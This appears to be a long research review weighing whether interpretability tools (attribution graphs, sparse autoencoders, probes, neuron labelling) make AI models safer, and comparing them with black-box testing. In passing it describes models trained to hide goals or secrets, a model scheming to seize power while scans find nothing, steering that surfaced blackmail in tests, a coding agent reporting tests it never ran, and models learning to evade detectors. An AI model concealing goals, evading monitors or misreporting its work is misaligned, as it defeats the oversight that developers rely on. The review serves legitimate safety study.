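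The interval would often be wider in practice. If the 40 trials use only five models, one unusually easy model can affect eight results. Having both groups work on the same models helps, because the researchers can then compare the groups' success on each model.

An interpretability tool can also be useful even if it does no better on average than black-box methods. If auditors find half of the hidden goals with either method, the average added value is zero, but the two methods may find different goals. A company that used both would then find more than with either alone. The fair test is to compare a team that uses both with a black-box team that gets the same total budget.

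### The framework of Barez and colleagues

Measuring whether interpretability adds value requires a task with a score. Barez and colleagues propose five dimensions for judging an explanation itself. They find that researchers use incompatible measures, often present selected examples, and may leave out failures and simple baselines.

Their first dimension, attribution faithfulness, is whether the importance that a method assigns to a component matches the component's measured effect. In the Dallas example, the graph gives the Texas features a large influence on the answer "Austin". Researchers can test this by replacing those features' activations with reference values and recording the change:

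effect = performance of the original model − performance after the replacement

They repeat this over many prompts and check whether the method's scores rise and fall with the effects.

Completeness is how much of the behaviour the explanation covers. For a sparse autoencoder, one measure is loss recovery, where loss is the model's prediction error:

loss recovery = (loss with reconstruction − loss with ablation) / (original loss − loss with ablation)

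"Ablation" here means replacing the activations with something uninformative, such as zeros. In a made-up example, the original loss is 2.0, ablation raises it to 5.0, and the autoencoder's reconstruction gives 2.3, so the recovery is 2.7/3.0, or 90%. The formula doesn't show whether the missing 10% is trivial or contains what a safety team is looking for.

A finding is stable if it survives changes that shouldn't matter, such as a different random seed or a reworded prompt. A "deception feature" that disappears when researchers retrain the same autoencoder would not be stable.

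The fourth dimension, causal validity, has three parts: necessity, sufficiency and specificity. Suppose a model names the right state capital 80% of the time, but only 20% of the time when researchers replace the activations in a proposed circuit. The circuit's necessity is the share of accuracy lost, 1 − 0.20/0.80, or 0.75. If the model still gets 60% right when they replace everything outside the circuit, its sufficiency is the share of accuracy kept, 0.60/0.80, also 0.75. Specificity is the circuit's effect on the target behaviour as a share of its total effect on that behaviour and a set of control behaviours. If replacing the circuit lowers accuracy by 60 points on state capitals and by 20 points on each of two unrelated tasks, specificity is 60/(60 + 20 + 20), or 0.6. Barez and colleagues recommend repeating the necessity and sufficiency tests with random sets of components of the same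 size. They report that circuits typically explain 60 to 80% of the variation in a behaviour, and are rarely small, necessary and sufficient at the same time.

The last dimension is human interpretability, measured by how much an explanation helps people perform a task rather than by how satisfying it feels. People predict a model's behaviour on new inputs, or try to repair an error, with and without the explanation. The difference in their success is close to added value, except that added value is measured against the best alternative rather than against no explanation.

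Barez and colleagues concede that the thresholds for success are somewhat arbitrary, that human studies are slow and expensive, and that a method may do well on factual recall and badly on reasoning. A more serious problem for the safety argument is that an explanation of how a model recalls state capitals could score perfectly on all five dimensions without showing that interpretability makes models safer. The baselines they suggest, including random directions and single neurons, are also ways of looking inside the model, although they criticise the field elsewhere for neglecting behavioural baselines. So the framework is a good test of premise 2 but only a partial test of premise 3. The survey describes the step from mechanistic understanding to safer systems as "largely untested".

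Existing methods don't yet meet even simpler scientific standards. *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (2026) rates four families of methods on whether their claims are falsifiable, reproducible and able to predict behaviour, and none meets all three criteria. Probes do well on reproducibility and get a "maybe" on the other two, while sparse autoencoders fail on reproducibility.

### Proxy tasks and models trained to misbehave

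Researchers can't test a tool on models that don't exist yet to see whether it will catch deception. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, Nanda and colleagues therefore pair each distant goal, which they call a North Star, with a proxy task on a current model. For example, one goal is to stop models from acting differently when they are tested, and its proxy task is to suppress this behaviour in a model that already shows it. They consider a proxy good only if success on it would convince researchers that they had come closer to the goal.

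A proxy task can test how well researchers understand a model, as well as how well they can control it. The task can be a simple prediction, as long as researchers state it in terms of the model's behavior. Nanda and colleagues are more persuaded by a steering vector that increases blackmail in a test than by a feature that seems "causally meaningful" and has a description that mentions evaluation awareness.

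Proxies are vulnerable to Goodhart's law: a measure tends to become less useful once people optimise for it. A lie detector that reacts only when a model writes "I should lie now" could get an excellent benchmark score and miss every strategic liar. In the work on Claude Sonnet 4.5, several steering vectors completely stopped the model from mentioning that it was in a test, but didn't lead to the blackmail that appeared with other vectors. A team aiming only for fewer mentions of testing would have stopped too early. Aiming for more blackmail would have been worse, because the team might have found a vector that creates bad behaviour instead of one that reveals it.

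Nanda and colleagues sensibly advise researchers to attack their own proxies regularly and replace any that no longer track the goal, but they don't explain how to notice when that happens. A partial solution would be to have other people build a second task that nobody optimises for, and check whether gains on the proxy carry over to it.

Many proxy tasks use model organisms, which are models that researchers train to misbehave in a known way so that they can score an auditor's guess. But the training may leave traces that natural misbehaviour wouldn't. Karvonen and colleagues mention models trained to conceal a secret word. An auditor can look at which concepts are active just before the model replies and pick out one that appears nowhere in the conversation. Gemma's mistake about the random numbers was caused by something in the conversation itself, so an auditor looking for an unrelated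 concept would have found none.

The results also depend on how researchers trained the model. *AuditBench* (2026), a collection of 56 models with 14 kinds of hidden behaviour, found that models were easier to audit when they had learned the behaviour from invented documents rather than example conversations. Nobody knows which of these two kinds of model a future frontier model would more closely resemble. *The Model Organism Lottery* (2026) tested four white-box techniques on models trained in several ways. The training method that made a model easiest to interpret mostly depended on the behaviour, the technique and the model's architecture. The paper concludes that benchmarks built on narrowly trained models "seem to paint an optimistic picture" of the tools.

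Better model organisms might help. *How to train your model organism* (2026) says that a model organism should reliably show the intended behaviour, keep its general abilities, and produce natural-looking text and activations on ordinary prompts. According to the paper, the 2025 hidden-goal experiment by Marks and colleagues reported only on the intended behaviour. If implanted behaviours are easier to find than natural ones, a tool's failure on them is more informative than its success.

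Karvonen and colleagues avoid implanted behaviour, but their test uses questions that anyone can answer by running the edited prompt, without an interpretability tool. They argue that the tools matter most where no other method can check them, for example in deciding whether a model's unstated awareness of being evaluated caused a behaviour, so researchers have to practise on questions of the same form whose answers they can check. Inferring from success on these questions that a tool will work on the others is reasonable if both kinds depend on similar things inside the model, but that is hard to establish when the answers can't be checked.

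### Breakthroughs that nobody planned

Near-term tasks may be a poor guide to research whose value nobody can foresee. *In Defense of Curiosity* (Bau, 2025) responds to the DeepMind team's plan with the example of Venetian glassmakers, who were making clearer glass for Renaissance dinner tables and could not have chosen "find the moons of Jupiter" as a proxy task. Interpretability researchers may similarly discard important techniques for failing the wrong test.

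Leo Gao argues in *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* that researchers should still try to understand networks fully, partly because knowing the mechanism makes it much easier to work out what is happening. Gao also thinks the field has made plenty of progress towards simple and faithful circuits. There is some precedent for indirect benefits. In *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research*, Christopher Potts credits the discovery of induction heads, parts of a model that help it continue repeated patterns, with leading to better designs for another kind of language model. That was a gain in capability and doesn't show that understanding makes models safer.

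The DeepMind team concedes that basic science may well produce rare, very large successes that focused work would miss, and its members disagree about how much of it the field needs. Their main reply is that one more researcher should favor focused work. Many researchers find curiosity-driven work the most appealing, so the field probably already has too much of it relative to its value. They also say their two-week limit is a point for deciding whether to continue, and a researcher who gives up on one approach can try another on the same problem.

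This is a decent reply about how to divide people's time, but it depends on a guess about the field's current balance. It also applies less to some kinds of research than others, since the team accepts that work on new architectures needs longer. The possibility of an unplanned breakthrough is a reason to fund some open-ended research, but it isn't evidence that interpretability has made any model safer, or a reason to excuse a tool that its developers already recommend for safety work.

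### What would count against each premise

A claim that interpretability can help is easy to support and hard to refute, since one clear success is enough to establish it and no single failure can rule it out. The five premises are more testable if their defenders also commit to what their excuses predict:

| Premise | Result that would count against it | What a defender could reply | What the reply predicts |
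|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Models represent the property | Across many models, no simple probe predicts lies on new topics better than someone reading the text | The property is spread across many tokens, or the labels were wrong | A specified new probe or better labels will succeed |
| 2. Tools recover it accurately | Random directions have the same effects as the tool's features, or its explanations fail on new cases | The tool was immature, or the testers used it badly | An improved version will pass the same test |
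| 3. Tools beat the alternative | Large, fair comparisons leave room for only a trivial gain | The tasks were too easy for black-box methods | The gain will grow when models reveal less in their text |
| 4. The advantage lasts | Detectors fail after further training or on the next model | Developers can keep detectors out of training and rebuild them | Rebuilding will restore accuracy at an affordable cost |
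| 5. Developers act and the model is safer | Developers ignore warnings, or act on them and see no improvement | The company is at fault, or its successes are secret | Companies that act will have fewer incidents, and outside assessors will confirm the successes |

Premise 1 is the hardest to refute, because a failed search never proves that a property is absent, and a defender can always propose a more powerful probe. But a powerful enough probe can compute the answer itself instead of reading it from the model, so this defence could leave the premise claiming almost nothing. It is more useful to test whether fairly simple tools can read the property, and the premise's defenders should say how simple before the search begins.

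For premise 2, Karvonen and colleagues offer several possible explanations for their negative result. Activations may not contain enough information about causes, current tools may fail to extract it, or the agents may need better instructions for using the tools. Testing these explanations requires different experiments, so a defender of the premise shouldn't move from one explanation to the next without running any.

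Premise 3 needs a definition of "trivial". Suppose a company decides that a gain below 5 points isn't worth the expense. If the true gain is zero and both groups succeed about half the time, researchers would need nearly 770 trials in each group for the interval to typically extend only 5 points either side of zero. Human auditors could hardly run that many trials, but AI agents might. The forty-trial study's upper limit of +37 is far too high to refute the premise.

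The defender's reply to a negative result on premise 3 is plausible, especially if models' written reasoning is becoming less informative, but it moves the claim towards cases where nobody can check the tool. Researchers could test the reply with a series of models trained to reveal progressively less in their text. If black-box auditors get worse and the tool's added value doesn't rise, the reply is wrong.

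The usual defence of premise 4 is that developers can rebuild the detector for every new model. That changes the claim from a lasting advantage to one that has to be renewed with each model. The work may still be worthwhile. Developers already repeat many of their tests for each release, and any comparison of the detector with those tests should include the work of rebuilding it. A detector that fails because the model has learned to avoid it is a more serious problem, because a rebuilt one may only appear to work.

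A failure of premise 5 might be only weak evidence against the science, since a company can receive an accurate warning from an interpretability tool and launch the model anyway. But the claim that interpretability makes released models safer depends on what companies do with it, so defenders of the claim have to count those cases. There may also be successes that companies have kept secret, but outsiders have no reason to give them much weight until a company lets someone independent examine the records.

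## Are the explanations true and complete?

An explanation of a model is false if it describes steps the model never takes, and incomplete if it omits steps that matter. Premise 2 requires tools that avoid both errors well enough for the job in models of frontier size. The most detailed attempt so far is the attribution graph, such as the one Anthropic's researchers drew for the Dallas sentence.

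### How researchers build an attribution graph

Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, begin by replacing the model's MLPs, whose neurons they consider hard to read, with a substitute called a cross-layer transcoder. A sparse autoencoder rewrites an activation as a sum of features. A transcoder uses features to predict what an MLP will output from what goes into it, so each feature stands for something the MLP does. "Cross-layer" means that a feature which reads the activation at one layer can contribute to the MLP outputs at that layer and all later ones:

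MLP output at layer L ≈ Σ (activity of feature × its output direction for layer L)

The sum runs over the features at layer L and every earlier layer. As with a sparse autoencoder, training minimises the squared error plus a penalty for using many features.

The substitute only roughly copies the original model. For a small 18-layer model, the substitute built with the largest transcoder, which had 10 million features, matched the original's most likely next token 50% of the time. The test used only tokens that the original predicted correctly with less than 80% confidence, so easy tokens didn't inflate the score.

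To study a particular prompt, they therefore patch the copy. They add error terms equal to whatever the features failed to reproduce, and they hold fixed the attention pattern, which is how much each token draws on each earlier one. The patched copy then gives exactly the same output as the original on that prompt. This match is no evidence that the copy works the way the model does, because the error terms would make up any difference even if the features were badly wrong.

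Fixing the attention pattern also makes the features' direct effects on each other additive:

influence of feature s on feature t = activity of s × weight from s to t

The total input to t is the sum of these influences. Suppose a Texas feature has an activity of 4 and a weight of 0.5 to a feature for saying "Austin", so it contributes 2, and an error term contributes 1. The Texas feature then accounts for two thirds of the total input of 3, and the remaining third comes from something the transcoder missed.

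A short prompt can produce millions of these connections. The researchers prune those with little effect on the output. This typically removes nine tenths of the nodes and loses a fifth of the explained behaviour. The remaining graph often has hundreds of nodes and tens of thousands of connections, so the researchers group related features by hand, under labels such as "say a capital", into a diagram that fits on a page.

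The finished diagram is a hypothesis about the original model. Researchers test it by suppressing or strengthening groups of features in that model and checking whether the results match the diagram. In the Dallas case, suppressing the Dallas features weakened the Texas features but hardly affected the "say a capital" features, as expected from the diagram.

### A rhyme planned in advance

Lindsey and colleagues also used the method to find out how Claude 3.5 Haiku writes rhymes. They gave it the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", and it wrote a second line ending in "rabbit". They expected the model to wait until the end of the line to choose a word that rhymed and made sense.

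The graph instead showed that features for "rabbit" and "habit" were active at the line break, before Claude had written any of the second line, and that features for the rhyming sound had activated them. If Claude was planning the ending there, changing those features at the line break should change the last word. The researchers suppressed the "rabbit" and "habit" features and strengthened a feature for "green", which they had found in another poem. This changed the probability of the final word when they did it at the line break, but not at other tokens.

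This is strong evidence for the planning explanation, because we would not expect an improvising model to be sensitive at that one token. The researchers also chose their labels and groups before measuring the effects, which left them less room to adjust the explanation to fit the results. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues later found a similar plan using natural language autoencoders, a quite different tool.

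However, Lindsey and colleagues found features for planned words in only about half of the poems they investigated. Perhaps Claude doesn't always plan, or perhaps the transcoder had no feature for some of the words Claude was planning to use. This uncertainty hardly matters for a poem, but it would matter if investigators were checking whether a model had planned to sabotage some code. If they found no features for such a plan, they couldn't tell whether the model had no plan or the transcoder lacked the features to show it.

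### What the graphs leave out

Lindsey and colleagues say the graphs gave them "satisfying insight" for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, including the poem. They also say that even the successful graphs captured a small fraction of the model's mechanisms. The one-quarter figure is their rough estimate of how often they were satisfied, on prompts they chose, so it may not predict how well the method would work on an unfamiliar safety problem.

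Attention is the largest known gap in attribution graphs. A graph shows which information moved from one token to another, but not why the model moved it. Ameisen and colleagues had a model complete the acronym of an invented "National Digital Analytics Group" after giving it the N. The graph traced the letters D, A and G to their words but showed almost no influence from the word "National". The researchers suspect that "National" mainly affected where the model directed its attention. People investigating a dangerous action might most need to know why the model attended to one sentence in a very long prompt, and an attribution graph wouldn't show them that.

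The interventions have limits too. When researchers change a feature, they often hold the earlier layers at the altered values, so the direct effects within those layers automatically agree with the graph. Lindsey and colleagues therefore give the most weight to changes in the model's output, but a different mechanism from the one in the graph can still produce those changes.

Training may even encourage a transcoder to misrepresent the steps a model takes. *Cross-Layer Transcoders Are Incentivized to Learn Unfaithful Circuits* tests the method on a toy network whose real mechanism the researchers knew. The transcoder replaced a calculation with several steps with a sum of one-step calculations. It still predicted the network's behaviour, and the penalty for using many features encouraged the replacement. In the Dallas example, this kind of error would link Dallas directly to Austin and omit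 Texas, hiding the kind of unspoken intermediate step that makes the graphs interesting for safety. The Dallas graph did show Texas, so the error isn't universal, and the evidence that it happens in real language models is preliminary.

Other groups can at least use the method. Researchers from Google DeepMind, EleutherAI, Goodfire and Decode have worked with Anthropic to replicate and extend it, according to the interpretability site Neuronpedia.

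### Measured faults in sparse autoencoders

Transcoders are closely related to sparse autoencoders, whose faults researchers have studied for longer. Most of the measurements below come from 2023 to 2025, and newer versions may do better on some of them.

Reconstruction error is easy to underestimate. Bushnaq (2024), in *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform*, estimated that inserting one leading autoencoder at one layer usually made a model predict text only about as well as a model trained with less than a tenth, or even a hundredth, of the computing power. Papers often make this damage look small by reporting loss recovery, which compares inserting the autoencoder with deleting the activations.

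The problem is that the last small reductions in loss are by far the most expensive. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, fitted a curve that is roughly

loss ≈ 1.69 + k × compute^(−0.15)

where k is a constant. Take the earlier made-up autoencoder that raised a model's loss from 2.0 to 2.3 and scored 90% on loss recovery. The gap above the floor of 1.69 went from 0.31 to 0.61. On this curve, a model with that much larger gap has had 80 to 90 times less training compute. Neel Nanda replied to Bushnaq that finding the right curve for a given model is hard, so the conversion is only rough. But OpenAI got a similar answer for its own autoencoder with 16 million features. Running GPT-4's activations through it gave the loss of a model trained with about 10% of GPT-4's compute, as Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024) reported in *Scaling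 and Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders*.

The features also depend on the size of the dictionary. In *Towards Monosemanticity* (2023), Bricken, Templeton and colleagues found a feature for base64, a way of writing data as letters and digits. A larger dictionary split it into three features, one mostly for digits, one mostly for letters, and one for base64 that encoded ordinary text. All of these are reasonable concepts, so if features keep splitting as the dictionary grows, it is unclear which dictionary lists the concepts the model really uses. *The strong feature hypothesis could be wrong* questions the assumption that a large enough catalogue of features would describe a model completely.

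Absorption is more troublesome for safety. In *A is for Absorption*, Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024) studied features that appeared to detect the first letter of a word. One seemed to mean "starts with S" but did not activate on the word "short", because a separate feature for "short" had absorbed the information about its first letter. Training encourages this because the sparsity penalty is lower when one feature is active instead of two. In the same way, a feature labelled "deception" could work on most examples but fail to activate on a kind of deception common enough to have its own feature. A reviewer who reads only the passages where the "deception" feature is active would miss those cases.

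Retraining an autoencoder also changes its dictionary of features. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained autoencoders on the same data with different random starting values. For autoencoders with about 131,000 features, trained on one MLP of Llama 3 8B, only 30% of the features were shared between runs. The other 70% could still be accurate, since each run may find different real features. But a feature's absence from one dictionary is weak evidence that the model lacks the concept.

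In *Sparse Autoencoders Can Interpret Randomly Initialized Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained autoencoders on language models with random weights. An automated system that labels features and tests the labels gave them scores similar to those for trained models. Text is full of regularities, and some of them remain in a random network's activations. A feature that is active whenever the word "Tuesday" appears is easy to label, whether or not the model has learned anything about Tuesdays. High scores of this kind are therefore weak evidence about a model's learned computations, and any claim about those computations needs a random network as a control.

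### Are large models too complex to explain?

These faults may come from the field's aim rather than its youth. Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, and Laura Hiscott argue in *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (2025) that the aim is mistaken. They regard AI models as complex systems, whose behaviour emerges from a huge number of interacting parts, and doubt that anyone can compress a terabyte-sized model into an explanation a person can grasp. They would rather work from the top down, starting with patterns spread across the whole network, as people do when they build steering vectors.

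The size of large models supports doubts that a readable explanation of one could be complete. A model with a trillion weights, at two bytes each, takes up two terabytes. A long book contains about one megabyte of text, so a book explaining the whole model would be about two million times smaller than the model.

In *Does Circuit Analysis Interpretability Scale?*, Lieberum, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) studied how Chinchilla, a DeepMind model with 70 billion parameters, picks the letter of the right answer to a multiple-choice question. They found the attention components responsible and proposed a fairly simple explanation, that the components track an answer's position in the list. Even for this very small skill, a lot of work produced an explanation that proved only partly right when the researchers replaced A, B, C and D with random letters.

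But this objection is weaker than it first appears, because much of those two terabytes probably consists of facts about the world, which an explanation of the model's behaviour could leave out. Most safety questions are also narrow. A developer doesn't need to know how a coding agent writes poetry to learn why it reported tests that it never ran. And a person might not need to understand the whole explanation if AI agents can read some of it.

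The objection is much stronger against a claim that an explanation is complete. A developer who wants to rule out every dangerous mechanism can't decide in advance which parts of the model to skip, because a hidden goal might be in one of them.

### Cammarata's case for reading neurons

Cammarata thinks researchers made the problem harder by giving up on neurons. In 2023 the evidence against neurons looked overwhelming. When Bricken and colleagues rated neurons in a small model on a scale from 0 to 14, the median neuron got 0, meaning the rater couldn't form any hypothesis about it. An OpenAI project that Cammarata started found that about 1.7% of neurons were interpretable by its most generous measure.

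The October 2026 essay reports very different figures from preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B, an open model from Alibaba. A neuron's output can be positive or negative, and each of these two directions is called a "pole". About 90% of neuron poles had one main job, another 7% had two related jobs, and 2 to 4% were not yet understood.

Part of the difference comes from better tools, and part from a new idea of what counts as one job. Cammarata describes a neuron that detected the letters "iy", then grew during training to detect "diy", and then "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Someone who looked only at the finished neuron might have called its jobs unrelated. Cammarata calls this pattern recursive generalization and thinks it explains most neurons that seem to do several things. A clever enough reader could find a link between almost any two things, so Cammarata proposes watching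 neurons grow during training, which is a better test than looking for a link afterwards. Cammarata also acknowledges that the 90% depends on how many weak activations the researchers count and on what they regard as "one thing".

The companion paper, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), has firmer evidence. It studied Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model, which sends each token to a few of its many small MLPs (experts). Setting the weakest 92.2% of the chosen experts' neuron activations to zero raised the model's loss by only 2.9%. AI agents then wrote short descriptions of neurons. Given a description, another model could tell with 95% accuracy whether a neuron would fire in a passage, compared with random text. It could also simulate strong activations well enough to undo 73% of the repairable damage from deleting the neuron. According to the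 paper, some neurons do have unrelated functions.

These results are impressive, but the tests vary in difficulty. Random text is an easy comparison because it rarely contains borderline cases for a neuron that responds to Colorado. The 73% figure comes from a better test, which uses the description to predict how strongly the neuron fires at each token. Bushnaq's warning about small changes in loss also applies here. If the model's loss were 2.0, a 2.9% increase would, on the same rough curve, be equivalent to losing two thirds of its training compute. That would still be much less than the damage Bushnaq estimated for a single autoencoder.

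Other researchers disagreed sharply about how much difference the essay made. *Media Monitor* (2026) summarises their comments to MIT Technology Review. Chris Potts of Stanford called the essay little more than a hunch. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center estimated that under 0.01% of a leading model's internals are understood. Nanda found the work interesting but didn't think it significantly changed the big picture. Cammarata agreed that some readers had taken the claims too far, and said that how much combinations of neurons matter is still an open question.

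Hilton's 0.01% and Cammarata's 90% may measure different things, so they don't necessarily contradict each other. Similarly, someone could know what 90% of the words in a language mean and have read almost none of its books.

inneratom-ai (2026), in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, supplies numbers for this. The study applied Goodfire's limit of a 2.9% rise in loss to 23 open models and counted how many neurons each had to keep. Larger models needed a smaller share of their neurons. In Google's Gemma 3 family, the share fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest. But larger models have so many more neurons that the number needed for each token rose from about 14,000 to about 286,000. The same number rose in the other three families of ordinary models, though by as little as 1.4 times in one of them.

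Even if every neuron had a clear label, an explanation of a single word from the largest Gemma model might have to cover 286,000 neurons. An explanation of one particular choice could probably use far fewer, because most of the neurons may be doing things like keeping grammar right. Still, a new version of Hendrycks and Hiscott's objection applies, because the whole may be too large to follow even if its parts are readable.

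Two researchers at Anthropic give Cammarata partial support. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) look at both what makes a neuron fire and what it adds to the model's output. One neuron in a Llama model fires on a prompt about who wrote the fourth Gospel and on one about John the Ripper, a program that cracks passwords. It adds the word "John" in both cases, so its role is more consistent than the prompts alone suggest. They found that a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled. They also found that a model usually stores a fact across many neurons, although most of those neurons are related to the fact.

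Neurons are also only part of a model. Linsefors (2026), in *I don't expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, agrees that neurons probably don't share concepts in the way researchers feared, but expects concepts to be compressed that way in the running total that passes from layer to layer. If so, concepts would still overlap in the information that passes between neurons.

The texts used in these tests matter too. testingthewaters wants Goodfire to try jailbreaks, gibberish, and patterns that a model has to learn from the prompt itself, because interpretability is supposed to explain behaviour in situations nobody expected. This seems right, since a description that predicts a neuron's behaviour on ordinary web pages may not hold in those situations, which matter most for safety.

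### Models trained to be readable

Another way to get better explanations is to train a model that is easier to explain. In November 2025, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI published *Weight-Sparse Transformers Have Interpretable Circuits*. They trained small language models with nearly all of the weights forced to zero, so each neuron had only a few connections. For each of several simple tasks, they then deleted as much of the model as they could without ruining its performance. The circuits that remained were about 16 times smaller than those from ordinary models with a similar loss.

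In one task, the model had to close quoted text in Python code with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. In an early layer, one neuron detects quotation marks and another distinguishes single from double. A later attention component finds the opening mark and copies its type to the end of the text, and the model outputs the matching mark. A programmer could check the whole mechanism in a few minutes, which isn't possible with any graph of Claude.

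Gao and colleagues estimate that their sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times more computing power to train and run than ordinary models of the same ability. Larger sparse models gave a better trade-off between ability and readability, but the researchers couldn't keep them readable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights, and some frontier models have trillions of weights. No company is likely to use a thousand times more computing power for a product, so the approach would have to become far more efficient, or else help to explain ordinary models. The researchers have preliminary results on explaining ordinary models, from training a sparse model alongside an ordinary one and learning to translate between the two models' activations.

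If Cammarata is right, much of this overhead is unnecessary. The improvements that made InceptionV1's last layer readable didn't require a larger model, and retrained versions stayed broadly readable across a 300-fold range of sizes. But readable neurons are a weaker result than the quotation-mark circuit, in which the researchers could also follow every connection. An image classifier is also much simpler than a language model that plans and uses tools.

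### How accurate an explanation has to be

Current tools are accurate enough to suggest hypotheses. If a graph gives useful insight on one prompt in four, an investigator who tries ten prompts has a 94% chance of at least one success, assuming the successes are independent. They probably aren't, since ten prompts about the same behaviour may all fail for the same reason, but a failed graph only wastes the investigator's time.

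An explanation of why a model did something harmful has to meet a higher standard. It must identify the main cause, and its predictions must hold when researchers intervene in the original model, as they did for the account of the rhyme. It can omit most of the network, as long as it doesn't leave out a rival cause. Attribution graphs can meet this standard for some short prompts. They are much less suited to an agent that has worked for hours, because each graph covers a single token.

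A monitor can be useful without explaining a model's mechanism, but its signal must be reliable on the unusual and adversarial inputs it will encounter in use. Using interpretable components doesn't guarantee this. Shone and Dunlap (2026, *Part 2*) found that neurons chosen by an AI agent or by a simple similarity search were usually worse at detecting harmful text than classifiers trained on labelled examples.

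Developers need to find all the important routes to a bad behaviour to repair a model by editing its internals. If the model spreads a dangerous skill across many neurons, as models seem to do with facts, disabling the one route shown in a diagram may leave the skill intact. Developers can find some of these failures by testing the edited model, so a partial explanation may be good enough for a first attempt.

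A guarantee cannot rely on that kind of trial and error. Barez and colleagues warn that guarantees built on incomplete understanding "may fail unexpectedly", and even the best current results leave much unexplained. Suppose that 3% of the neurons in the largest Gemma model could not be explained, about the share that Cammarata reports for Qwen3-32B. At 286,000 neurons per token, more than 8,000 unexplained neurons would be involved in each token. A developer would have to show that none of them helps to carry out a hidden goal, alone or in combination with neurons that look harmless.

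## Does looking inside beat testing from outside?

Charbel-Raphaël Segerie's *Against Almost Every Theory of Impact of Interpretability* (August 2023) argued that whatever someone wants to do with interpretability, they can probably do better without it. For example, Segerie thought that if DeepMind announced it had caught a language model deceiving people, it would most likely have caught the model through ordinary prompting. Segerie chose to risk overstating these claims so that readers would dispute them.

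One of Segerie's examples is the discovery of induction heads. Models learn to continue repeated patterns quite suddenly during training. Researchers could see this jump by measuring how well a model copied random text, and interpretability added only that induction heads appear at the same time. Segerie also doubts that a list of a model's features would reveal whether it is dangerous. A model with a feature for guns might help someone shoot people, or it might be good at recognising guns, and a tester would have to watch its behaviour to find out which.

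The essay's argument about deception, borrowed from the safety researcher Evan Hubinger, is harder to answer. A deceptive model doesn't have to be thinking about deception when somebody scans it. A model that has never had a chance to seize power may have no plan for doing so, just as a robot that cleans a factory has no plan for a jungle. Even a perfectly accurate scan could then find nothing, although the model would seize power if it got the chance.

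These are reasons to expect little added value, but they don't measure it. One reply, *Against blanket arguments against interpretability*, points out that such a sweeping critique has to show that interpretability makes no noticeable difference in the vast majority of plausible futures. That is hard to show by argument alone. Since 2025, researchers have run enough controlled comparisons to test a narrower version of the objection, about the tools that exist now.

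### Sparse autoencoders against simpler methods

In the 2025 test of sparse autoencoders that disappointed Google DeepMind's interpretability team, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues trained classifiers to recognise when a user intends harm, even if a jailbreak disguises the request. They used 4,046 training prompts and the activations of Gemma 2 9B, a small open model from Google. To make the task harder, they altered some dangerous-looking prompts to make them harmless, for example by asking only how many words the text contained. They then tested the classifiers on 3,850 prompts from other collections, with jailbreaks and alterations that had not appeared in training.

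An ordinary linear probe was nearly perfect on the unfamiliar prompts. Its AUROC, the chance that it scores a random harmful prompt above a random harmless one, was 0.999, where guessing would give 0.5. A classifier built on a single SAE feature couldn't fit the training data. One built on about 20 features could, but it was distinctly worse than the probe on unfamiliar prompts. Training the autoencoder further on chat data closed only about half the gap. The team had expected SAEs to do well on unfamiliar prompts because a classifier that uses only a few features, each standing for a concept such as violence, should have less opportunity to pick up accidental patterns in the training data.

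One cause is that the autoencoder discards relevant information. When the team trained a probe on the autoencoder's reconstructions instead of the original activations, performance fell by about 0.002 on familiar prompts and by 0.04 to 0.05 on unfamiliar ones. A better autoencoder might fix this. But "harmful intent" may also not be a combination of a few simple concepts, and then even a perfect dictionary of features wouldn't help much.

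Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) found a similar result across many datasets in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*. SAE classifiers rarely outperformed the alternatives, and did so mainly when the training labels contained many errors. In *takeaways from our recent work on sae probing*, the same researchers describe how promising results for SAEs kept disappearing once they had worked hard to improve the alternative. They had wanted SAEs to do better, which makes the negative result more credible.

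These results are bad for SAEs but not for white-box methods in general, since an ordinary probe reads activations too. To test Segerie's claim, researchers have to include methods that never look inside. Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025), in *AxBench*, did so with two sizes of Gemma 2 and sets of 500 concepts. In the detection task, a method had to recognise passages that contained a concept, such as the Golden Gate Bridge. In the steering task, it had to make the model work the concept into its answers to unrelated instructions. A language model graded each answer 0, 1 or 2 for including the concept (c), following the instruction (i) and fluency (f). The overall score was the harmonic mean:

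score = 3 / (1/c + 1/i + 1/f)

A zero on any of the three makes the score zero, so a method can't win by having the model babble about bridges. These are some of the average results:

| Method | Detection (AUROC) | Steering (0 to 2) |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting a language model | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| LoRA, a cheap form of fine-tuning | not tested | 0.615 |
| ReFT-r1, a direction trained for both tasks | 0.938 | 0.543 |
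| Difference between average activations | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| Ordinary probe | 0.940 | 0.098 |
| SAE feature chosen by its label | 0.695 | 0.165 |
| SAE feature chosen with labelled examples | 0.917 | 0.157 |
| Counting words | 0.914 | not tested |

Prompting was by far the best method for steering. The simplest white-box methods scored slightly higher than the others at detection, but a classifier that only counted words was within 0.03 of the best score, so the passages must have been fairly easy to tell apart by vocabulary. The detection scores therefore provide little evidence about how well these methods detect subtler properties such as lying. The ordinary probe was among the best methods for detection but among the worst for steering, so a direction that identifies a concept may be almost useless for controlling it.

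Later work has overturned part of this. Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, suspected that the SAE features in AxBench were poorly labelled. They relabelled features by matching them to the tags users put on posts on Stack Exchange, a group of question-and-answer sites. They kept the 50 best matches for each site and chose a separate steering strength for each feature. On several sites, the features then steered the larger Gemma model about as well as LoRA had in AxBench, though prompting still did better.

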